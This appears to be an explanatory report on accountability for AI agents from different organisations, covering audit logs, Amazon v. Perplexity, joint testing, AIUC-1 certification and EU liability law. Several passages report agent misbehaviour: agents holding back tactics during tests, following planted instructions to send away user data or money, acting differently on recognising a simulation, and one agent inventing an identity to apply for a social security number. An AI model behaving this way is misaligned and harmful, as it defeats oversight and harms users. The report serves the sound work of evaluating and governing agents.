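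Card rules may not help this buyer much. US consumer credit law counts the use of a credit card as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The buyer gave the agent a card and a $20,000 limit, and would receive the servers. The buyer would have a stronger case if the servers never arrived or were the wrong model, since card networks have separate procedures for those disputes. Otherwise, it probably has to rely on the marketplace's rules or on its contract with the agent's provider, whose software failed to recheck the limit.

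### Logs that stop at the company's door

To make that case against the provider, the buyer has to show what happened. Its access system recorded the new limit on Wednesday. The provider's log shows that the agent read the old limit on Monday, and the supplier's log shows an order on Thursday. Each log may be accurate, but if they use different names for the agent and different numbers for the order, an investigator can't be sure that they describe the same purchase. If the limit had instead changed only two minutes before the agent accepted, a three-minute difference between two companies' clocks could reverse the apparent order of events.

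Reid and colleagues propose a shared audit system with three parts. A common identity system links every agent to a principal that the other companies can check. Each company signs the records of what its own agents did. The combined log is tamper-evident, so any later change shows up. Logs often do this by including a fingerprint of the previous record in each new one. If the provider later changed Monday's record, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in Tuesday's record.

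As Reid and colleagues point out, signing a log only commits a company to its account, whether or not that account is true. The company could record a check that never took place, or leave out an embarrassing message. Joining the companies' logs makes some of this easier to catch. If the supplier's log contains a message from the buyer's agent and the buyer's log doesn't, at least one of the logs is wrong. Numbering the messages would also reveal a gap. But a false entry about a company's internal step, such as a limit check, has no counterpart in any other company's log.

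Companies have good reasons not to share their full logs, since the buyer's may contain the highest price it would pay and the supplier's may contain its costs. They could exchange only fingerprints of their logs during normal business and reveal the logs themselves if there is a dispute. An arbitrator could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the logs since the exchange. The companies need to agree to this before the purchase, because a company that is about to lose a dispute has little reason to share its logs.

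### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log can still run to hundreds of messages, so researchers have tried using language models to find the fault. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The researchers tried three methods: showing a model the whole record at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly narrowing the search to one half of it.

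The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 weren't good enough for practical use either.

West, Weng and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Abduct, Act, Predict* by having a model suggest a cause, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On the same data, this method found the right step 47% of the time in automatically built systems and 29% in hand-built ones, compared with 17% and 12% for their baseline. The models in both studies are now old. EAIR's auditor did much better in 2026, but it was looking for broken rules, which are easier to find than the single decisive step in a long record. Current models would very likely beat the 2025 figures, but a company still shouldn't refuse a refund or sue a supplier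 because a model picked out a particular agent.

It is better to use the model to pick out a few suspicious steps, then test each one by rerunning the task several times with that step corrected and seeing whether the failure disappears. When all the agents belong to one company, this is possible but expensive. In the server purchase, the buyer can't rerun the supplier's agent without the supplier's help, and would have to use a substitute that may bargain differently.

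The definition of a decisive step also causes a problem here. The manager made the earliest mistake by entering $20,000 instead of $10,000, and entering the right figure would have prevented the bad deal. But the company corrected the figure before the purchase, and the agent missed the correction because its software didn't check again. An engineer would fix the software. Which mistake should make someone liable is a legal question, and finding the earliest one doesn't answer it.

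### Amazon, Perplexity and a customer's permission

All of these arrangements depend on the seller being willing to deal with an agent, and Amazon was not. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Customers with Amazon accounts wanted to use the assistant, but Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this after the assistant began shopping there.

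Much of the argument was about identification. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short text called the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal that the customer had activated an AI agent. Amazon could have used such a string to block the assistant. Because an agent that identifies itself may lose access, its provider has a strong reason not to disclose it. This is a problem for any approach that relies on agents volunteering the identity that investigators need.

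Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued, though the judge had indicated that the decision was close. The court accepted that customers had given permission, but found that Amazon hadn't. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

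The appeal depended on who was using Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon argued that Perplexity was still responsible because its servers directed the assistant. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout.

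In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) sided with Perplexity on this point. The law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without permission, and Smith reasoned that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so it was the customer who entered Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Smith also worried that, under Amazon's reading, customers could face criminal charges for helping Perplexity break in.

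The court didn't decide whether a customer's permission overrides a store's refusal, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. In an earlier case, the same court had held Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed. Smith distinguished that case partly because the court had assumed, without discussing it, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook.

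The ruling also depends on how Comet works. Smith left open whether a company with more control over its agent could itself count as entering the store. An agent that runs on its provider's computers and logs in to Amazon from there would be a harder case, even if the customer gave the same instruction.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but customers had chosen to use it and might not blame Amazon. Amazon also pointed to security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. These weaknesses in Amazon's evidence don't show that shopping agents are safe. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it launched its own AI agents in 2025.

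Amazon then asked all the judges of the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal, because the ruling relied on a particular description of what those servers do.

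Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, also describes Amazon's shift from hacking law to contract law. The appeals court had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. The day before it filed the new complaint, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, because Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers saw a message that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

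Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly fair, because a delivery app lists restaurants to the public under its own name, whereas a shopping assistant uses an account the customer already has.

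Amazon has a simpler argument under contract law, but it would have to make it against its own customers. They agreed to the conditions of use, so the clearest breach is theirs when they send an agent. Amazon can close their accounts, but it would then lose the buyers it is trying to keep. A signed mandate wouldn't settle this conflict, since it would only prove what the customer wanted, which Amazon never seriously disputed.

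## Joint tests and certificates for agents from different organisations

A signed mandate shows what a customer authorised an agent to do, but not how the agent will behave when it interacts with another company's agent. Testing that requires running the two agents together, and usually neither company can do this alone. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap.

### Why nobody can test the whole system alone

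The home insurer on the repair platform can copy its own assessment agent into a test environment, but not the repairers' agents, because their instructions and tools are commercial secrets. A repairer can also switch its agent to a new model overnight without telling the insurer, and a repairer that rents its agent may not know when the model has changed.

A test can mislead even when it includes the right agents. A repairer's agent may bargain differently in a quiet month than in the week after a storm. Its owner may also have reasons to hide something, and Reid and colleagues warn that an agent could hold back a tactic during testing and use it once real money is at stake.

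Then there is the number of tests. Suppose ten organisations each have three versions of their agent in use, and a full test takes one version from each:

3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations

Run one after another at ten minutes per combination, the tests would take about 410 days, and most of the agents would have changed by then.

Checking only pairs of versions from different organisations takes far less testing. Ten organisations form 45 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of versions, so there are 405 pairs of versions in total. A run with all ten agents includes 45 of these, and a standard statistical design called an orthogonal array covers all 405 in 27 runs, three times each. A pair is tested only if its two agents interact during the run, so testers must check that they did.

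Testing agents in pairs misses any failure that takes three agents, such as the breach of the shop's $200 cap on credits. Testing every group of three versions from different organisations would require 3,240 combinations. These figures don't count the different claims, customers and prompts that each combination could face.

### Simulations, shared tests and live trials

The insurer can start on its own by building imitation repairers. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible counterparties, which could include copies of the company's own agent. But copies are a poor way to find misunderstandings. A copy of the insurer's agent would probably not have mistaken "approved" for an order, as the repairer's agent did, so the test would have missed the problem.

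Imitation repairers should therefore run on different models and follow instructions that the insurer's developers didn't write. Records of real exchanges would help make them realistic. Simulation is better suited to looking for weaknesses that attackers could use, because a hostile agent needn't resemble any particular repairer.

In a shared test environment, the platform sets up a sandbox with invented claims and fake money, and every participant enters the agent it uses for real work. Reid and colleagues propose making such tests a condition of membership and sharing the results. Repairers could keep their instructions secret by running their agents on their own computers and connecting them to the sandbox. This kind of test could have caught the misunderstanding about "approved" before anyone bought tiles.

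The sandbox also gives participants a chance to cheat, since a repairer could enter a politer version of its agent than the one it uses with customers. The platform can discourage this by comparing each agent's behaviour in the sandbox with its behaviour afterwards. The platform also has to decide how much to publish. Full transcripts would help everyone find faults, but they would also show rivals how each agent bargains.

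In a monitored live trial, the agents handle real claims with low limits. The insurer might allow 50 repairs under $500 each, have a person approve every payment and agree with repairers that either side can cancel. This is the only test in which the agents face real customers and incentives. But 50 repairs are too few to reveal a rare failure, and a mistake can hurt someone who never agreed to take part. Tests with access to the outside world need firm limits for the same reason. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents in its tests had acted on outside parties.

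The three methods find different faults, so a company with enough at stake should use all of them, in that order. If the repairers don't cooperate, the company has to go straight from its own simulation to a live trial, and should set lower limits to make up for the missing step.

### An international exercise in which the agents never met

Government institutes have tested agents jointly, in the sense that the institutes worked together rather than that agents from different organisations were tested together. In 2025, representatives of Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran an exercise through the international network of AI safety institutes. It was the network's third, after exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

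*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models, acting as agents, used simulated tools to work through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent read contained an instruction to send away the user's data or money. A third group left out important information, such as which of several people with the same name should receive a message.

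The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. English scored slightly higher overall, but only because of the larger model.

These rates measure competence as well as safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't get its tools to work, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. The 77% of tasks that the smaller model didn't pass therefore include refusals and technical failures as well as harmful acts. Each model also ran only once in each language, and some tools broke because the translators had changed a name in the task but not in the tool.

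The institutes also compared two judge models with human reviewers. One judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers. When a task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, the judges classed it as harmless.

In at least seven of the English runs, the agent appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. An agent that treats a test as a simulation may act differently when the application is real, but seven runs are too few to show in which direction.

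The UK led the second set of tests, on hacking puzzles, with the EU AI Office and Australia. They gave two other models ten attempts at each puzzle and varied the settings. The choice of puzzle set affected success most, while rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. On one set of 79 puzzles, one of the models solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, so a single attempt at those puzzles would have been weak evidence of what the model could do. After about five attempts, further attempts reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

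The institutes shared the work of testing, but in both sets each agent worked alone, so the exercise can't show how agents from different organisations behave together. It does show what organisers would have to settle before testing that. The institutes disagreed, for instance, about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. An insurer and a repairer would have similar arguments about what counts as a failure, and each would have a financial stake in the answer.

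The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), was published in July alongside a meeting in Seoul and guides outside evaluators through a test, from choosing what to measure to recording the results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents among the next subjects for guidance but doesn't mention another joint exercise. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers whole applications, which brings testing closer to real use. The UK and Australia also agreed in May to share evaluation methods and findings, but the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* contains no plan to test agents against each other.

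### Arenas still under construction

Reid and colleagues say a proper arena should run permanently, resemble real use and record what happens. Independent organisations should be able to enter their own agents, let them interact over long periods and see the results. Most existing environments fall short because one research team controls all the agents, as in Magentic Marketplace.

The most ambitious attempt to build a joint test comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million centred on an arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run the most successful organisation, while red teams will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses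 in the others. Anyone in the world will be able to enter, and the prize pool will be several million pounds, according to ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026).

ARIA first planned to launch the arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. The builders are Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. ARIA has published an initial specification and asked for comments.

As described, the design comes close to what Reid and colleagues want. The prizes should also attract people who are good at breaking systems, which a sandbox run by an insurance platform might not. But a contest is a poor way to measure how often ordinary agents fail, because the entrants choose to take part and the red teams will look for the most rewarding weaknesses. Contestants may overlook a failure in which two honest agents misunderstand the word "approved". A company could use the arena to learn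 which attacks work, then test its own and its partners' agents against them.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has a call for proposals that may lead to more research. The call draws on ARIA's thesis and on the Cooperative AI Foundation's catalogue of risks. It offers funding for studies but does not give companies a place to bring their agents for joint testing.

### AIUC-1, a certificate with insurance attached

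Companies can already buy a certificate while they wait for an arena. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched in July 2025 with a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and insurance to go with it. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to demand good controls and to check whether they work. Rune Kvist, a co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that this could work better than regulation or AI companies' voluntary promises, and predicted a $500 billion market for such insurance.

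The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, some of them optional. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A vendor must, for example, restrict which tools its agent can use, keep logs and have a plan for when the agent causes losses. According to AIUC's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI, for example, offers the audit of policies and operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

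The audit is annual, and the technical tests take place at least every three months. Testers try to manipulate the agent with hostile input and look for harmful answers, answers outside its job and invented facts. They also check whether it uses tools without permission and test for other serious risks the vendor has identified.

Interaction between agents gets much less attention. Under AIUC-1, vendors should encrypt messages between agents and make the agents prove their identity to each other. Optional controls include signing those messages, stopping one agent from silently inheriting another's permissions, and logging tasks that agents delegate. The quarterly tests don't have to include another organisation's agent, but a vendor could list interaction among its serious risks and ask for such a test.

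So the insurer and the repairer could both hold certificates, and an encrypted "approved" message from a verified sender could still cause the same mistake. In its submission, AIUC recommends that financial firms test agent-to-agent interactions before launch and regularly afterwards. This advice is sensible and goes further than the company's own standard.

AIUC discloses in the submission that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor and which agent to have certified. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Schellman, one of the accredited auditors,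 says that AIUC's team helps applicants find gaps at the start of the process, so AIUC advises an agent's owner before testing the agent.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified agents carelessly and those agents caused insurance claims. The strength of that argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC as earning commission from a partner insurer instead of carrying the full risk itself. If that's right, the incentive is weaker than the founders suggest. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it isn't neutral either.

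A certificate is still better evidence than a vendor's own claims. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. A buyer whose agents will deal with other companies should also ask whether any test included a counterparty agent. AIUC itself warns against relying on a small number of assurance providers or test methods, because everyone could then share the same false confidence.

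### From a claim to its evidence

AIUC also separates certification, which shows that a product met a list of criteria, from assurance, which concerns one particular use of the product. For the insurer, an assurance argument could start with the narrow claim that, on this platform and with the agents now in use, fewer than 1% of routine insurance claims lead to unauthorised repairs and none of these repairs costs more than $5,000. The argument would then need separate evidence for each part of that claim.

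| What has to be true | Evidence for it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble the real work | A random sample of recent claims, run with the repairers' current agents | Repairers enter a different version from the one they use |
| The agents rarely fail in the tests | 300 independent runs without an unauthorised repair | The runs reuse a few easy claims |
| Testers would notice a failure | Planted failures, and a count of how many the testers caught | A judge model that is too lenient |
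| A failure can't cost more than $5,000 | Attempts to get a larger order past the limit | Someone can place orders by another route |
| The system is still the one that the insurer tested | Version records and notices of changes | A repairer's model changes without notice |

The figure of 300 runs comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%:

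0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A system that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 runs without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time, so after 300 clean runs testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the insurer put all 4,000 of its daily claims through the platform, a rate just under 1% could still mean about 40 unauthorised repairs a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

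The bound is higher if the evidence in the other rows is weak. Suppose the testers used only 30 claims and ran each ten times. If the result depends entirely on the claim, they have 30 independent results instead of 300, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If their judge model catches only 70% of failures, 300 independent runs without a detected failure give a bound of about 1.4%.

Running more tests can't make up for conditions the tests leave out. Suppose one of ten repairers stayed out of the tests. It handles 10% of the work, and its agent always treats "approved" as an order. All 300 runs with the other nine could finish without errors while 10% of real claims go wrong. Running 3,000 tests with the same nine repairers would make the result look more certain without revealing the fault.

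The insurer should therefore write down in advance which changes reopen the claim. AIUC's submission lists many of them, including a new model, prompt, tool or data source, wider permissions, more customers and a serious incident or near miss. On a shared platform, the list also has to cover changes on the other side. A new repairer, a new version of a repairer's agent or a new definition of "approved" could each invalidate the result, even if the insurer has changed nothing.

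A change doesn't always require repeating every test. If one of the ten organisations adds a fourth version of its agent, there are 19,683 new full combinations but only 27 new pairs of versions. The platform could test those pairs first, then run larger groups on the tasks where a mistake would do the most damage. If the insurer only raises its spending limit, the first thing to recheck is the $5,000 cap, followed by whether the agents bargain differently with more to spend.

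Some changes will happen without notice. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring an agent regularly against a fixed internal baseline and updating the tests as the agent's environment changes. The insurer needs to do both. If its agent's results on the old tests drop, something in its own system has probably changed. If those results hold steady while disputes with repairers increase, the cause is more likely on the platform or in the repairers' agents. While it investigates, the insurer can require a person to approve each order placed with the repairers involved.

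## Who answers for harm: official guidance and liability law

Even good tests and careful approvals won't prevent every failure, and someone has to bear the resulting losses. Suppose a storm tears a hole in the roof of a house in the EU. The insurer's agent sets aside money for the repair and marks the job "secured" on the repair platform. The repairer's agent interprets "secured" to mean that the hole has been covered, so it moves the job from the next morning to three weeks later. It rains before the repair, a bedroom ceiling collapses, the homeowner breaks a wrist, and water ruins the furniture. The damage comes to €24,000.

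Neither company was obviously careless. The insurer's staff had used "secured" that way for years, and a repairer has good reason to visit uncovered roofs first after a storm.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. AI agents make this worse, because the people behind them may not know they contributed to anything.

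Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The ceiling would have survived if either agent had acted differently, so both acts were causes, and the test gives no reason to choose between them. The test can also imply that nobody caused a harm. Suppose a booking service can handle 100 requests a second, and it crashes when three companies' agents each send 60, for a total of 180. If any one company's agents had sent nothing, the service would still have received 120 and crashed, so under the but-for test none of the companies caused the crash.

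Some legal theorists prefer a different test, under which an act is a cause of harm if it is a necessary part of some set of acts sufficient to produce that harm. Requests from any two of the three companies are enough to crash the service, but requests from one are not, so each company's requests are a cause. But if 1,000 companies had each sent 0.18 requests a second, each company's requests would also be a cause, and it's hard to say what a company did wrong by sending about one request every six seconds.

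Calling a company "responsible" for a harm can mean that it caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, or has to pay for it. In the roof case, the two agents caused the delay. The platform may have had a duty to define "secured", even though it did nothing that day. A company that supplied one of the agents may have to pay if the law lets the homeowner claim from it without proving carelessness. Better records can help establish what caused a harm, but they can't settle who had a duty to prevent it or who should pay.

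### How official texts divide the work

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now in version 1.5), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, sets out the roles in the most detail. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). Both documents are advisory. The EU's AI Act is binding law, though much of it applies only to uses it classes as high-risk.

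| | Singapore's framework | Five Eyes guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers and agent providers | Disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data; offer access controls and logs | Give each agent its own identity, build in logs and points where people can step in, test against attacks | Model developers document their models for companies that build on them; providers of high-risk systems manage risks, test and document |
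| Deploying organisation | Remains accountable for what its agents do; limits them; settles suppliers' duties by contract | Monitors agents, keeps their permissions narrow, writes down who is legally accountable | For high-risk systems, follows the provider's instructions, assigns people to oversee them and keeps logs |
| Users | Follow usage policies, attend training, report problems | Not one of the groups addressed | No deployer's duties for purely personal use |
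| Other organisations' agents | Harder to test, especially without full access to them | Components to verify; no access for agents missing from a trusted registry | Covered only through their own providers and deployers |

All three mostly follow the supply chain, from the company that makes a model to the person who uses the agent. The insurer and the repairer aren't in the same chain. Neither supplies AI to the other, so neither can demand the other's documentation as a customer could.

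The Singapore framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, as the law firm Bird & Bird (2026) noted of the first version. IMDA advises organisations to divide responsibility internally and gives PwC Singapore's report-writing agents as an example. The business owner is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the system, and the people who use a draft must check it. This division leaves few gaps inside a company, but the insurer could have adopted it and still had nobody responsible for what "secured" meant to repairers. A company should therefore also name an owner for each point where its agents interact with another party's.

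IMDA's examples of outside parties are suppliers, such as model developers and companies that host tools. In another of its case studies, the drug company MSD restricts the agents in software it buys to that software's own ecosystem by default, because vendors may not have tested what happens when their agents act across platforms. The insurer can't restrict the repairer's agent in this way, because the purpose of the platform is to deal with that agent.

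The Five Eyes agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is sensible advice for a company new to agents, but it wouldn't have helped here. Marking a job "secured" looks like about the lowest-risk task an agent can do, and the danger came from what the other company's agent did next. A trusted registry wouldn't have helped either, because the repairer's agent would have been on it.

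The advice on investigations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners fits the roof case better. They recommend CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), which looks for the causes of an incident in the whole system and not only in a broken part. In the roof case, an investigator might find that no rule required a photo of the covered roof before anyone postponed the job. That finding would be more useful than deciding which agent misused a word, and it would hold whichever company has to pay.

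UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published another voluntary text, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, in February 2026. It covers both single agents and systems of several agents, and groups its advice to developers and deployers under the four functions of the US government's AI risk framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Organising by function helps a company find work that nobody is doing. It is less useful in a dispute, because two companies can each carry out all four functions for their own agents and still disagree about who should have made a particular check.

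### American standards for agents' identities

The US standards agency NIST has focused on identity and authorisation. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it develops voluntary guidelines, supports shared protocols and funds research into how agents can prove their identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In a later post based on those responses, NIST wrote that many of the weaknesses have troubled identity systems for decades.

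Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* points out that the project doesn't aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. Starting with agents that a company already controls makes sense, but it leaves out the Australian framework's open tier, where identity matters most. In November NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. A shared vocabulary should make incident reports easier to compare, but the taxonomy covers attacks, and the roof case didn't involve one.

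### What the frameworks miss

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover each of 193 threats to systems of several agents, using a three-point scale. They expected an average of at least 2, but the frameworks averaged 1.23 for threats that come from agents' unpredictability and 1.34 for data leaks.

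Nguyen and colleagues report that the highest-scoring framework, from the software security organisation OWASP, reached 65.3% coverage, but also that no framework covers the majority of any category. These results are consistent if scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. A framework that ignored every threat would then still get 33%, and OWASP's average score would be 1.96, slightly below the midpoint of 2.

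The list of threats has weaknesses. A generative AI model proposed about 1,700 candidates, and one certified professional did the first review. Counting threats also gives minor and disastrous ones equal weight. The general finding is still plausible because *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which compares frameworks used in audits, also found little coverage of agents outside a few texts from 2025 and 2026.

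Failures without an attacker can be harder to classify. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework with three failure modes: an agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or one of its tools malfunctions. The framework also counts the way agents are connected as a source of risk. But a company using these failure modes would have to record the collapsed ceiling as a failure of one agent or the other, which is the question in dispute.

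Gaps like these also matter in court. Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it fell short of reasonable care, and judges often look to industry practice to decide what reasonable care is. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, risk management for multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains is still partly a research problem. The insurer could therefore argue that no accepted practice required it to test words with repairers' agents. The position is even less clear in banking, where, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a bank's counterparties depend on the bank's own description of its agents, and US regulators left agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

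### The EU AI Act's chain of duties

The AI Act puts most duties on providers, which develop an AI system or put their name on it, and fewer on deployers, which use it in their work. A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For instance, an insurer that adapted a general office agent to set health insurance premiums would take on a provider's duties.

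Suppliers further up the chain also have duties. A company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Free open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose AI models. Developers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to companies that build on their models.

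The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems start later than originally planned under the "Digital Omnibus" deal that Parliament and the Council reached in May 2026. For listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

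Even then, they probably wouldn't apply to the roof case. The list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. A separate rule makes providers ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require an agent to identify itself to another agent. The Act is also designed mainly to prevent harm. A regulator can fine a company that breaks it, but the fine wouldn't pay to repair the homeowner's ceiling.

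### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent that the insurer installed in October would fall under the 1985 rules, unless a later update changed it substantially.

The new directive treats software as a product, including AI that a customer uses over the internet. The injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the homeowner's claim can be against the insurer if it built the agent itself. If the insurer rents the agent, the claim is against the agent's provider. A model developer can also be liable if its model is a defective component.

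Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The wrist, the ceiling and the furniture all qualify. A computer the homeowner used only for work would not, but one used for both work and games would. Purely financial losses don't count, so the directive wouldn't help a shopper whose agent overpaid or a company whose agent ordered the wrong servers.

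The hardest part would be proving a defect. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. The repairer's provider could reasonably have foreseen that other companies' agents would use the platform and sometimes use words differently, so an agent that postpones an urgent repair because of a single ambiguous word might be defective, even if it works perfectly by itself. The case against the insurer's provider is weaker, because that agent only reported that money was available. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product, so the provider could argue that the wording of its agent's report isn't covered.

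Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link once the homeowner shows that it is likely. Signed logs and mandates would be useful evidence.

If the court finds both agents defective, their providers are jointly and severally liable, so the homeowner can claim the full €24,000 from either. If the insurer's provider pays, it can seek a share from the repairer's provider under national law. A court might split the loss equally, in which case the insurer's provider would get €12,000 back. If the repairer's provider has gone bankrupt, the insurer's provider gets nothing back, but the homeowner still has the full €24,000.

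If only one agent is defective, its provider still owes the homeowner the whole amount, even if somebody else's agent contributed to the harm. If neither agent is defective, neither provider owes anything under the directive. The rule on several liable companies doesn't change this, because it applies only when each company is already liable.

The homeowner could then sue for negligence under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

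### When software makes a contract

The homeowner also has a contract with the insurer and may be better off relying on it. If the policy promises a prompt repair, the insurer has to provide one, whatever its software did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had misinformed a customer about discounted fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

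In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the party they dealt with personally. Software has no money and can't be sued, so any claim has to be made against a person or company behind it.

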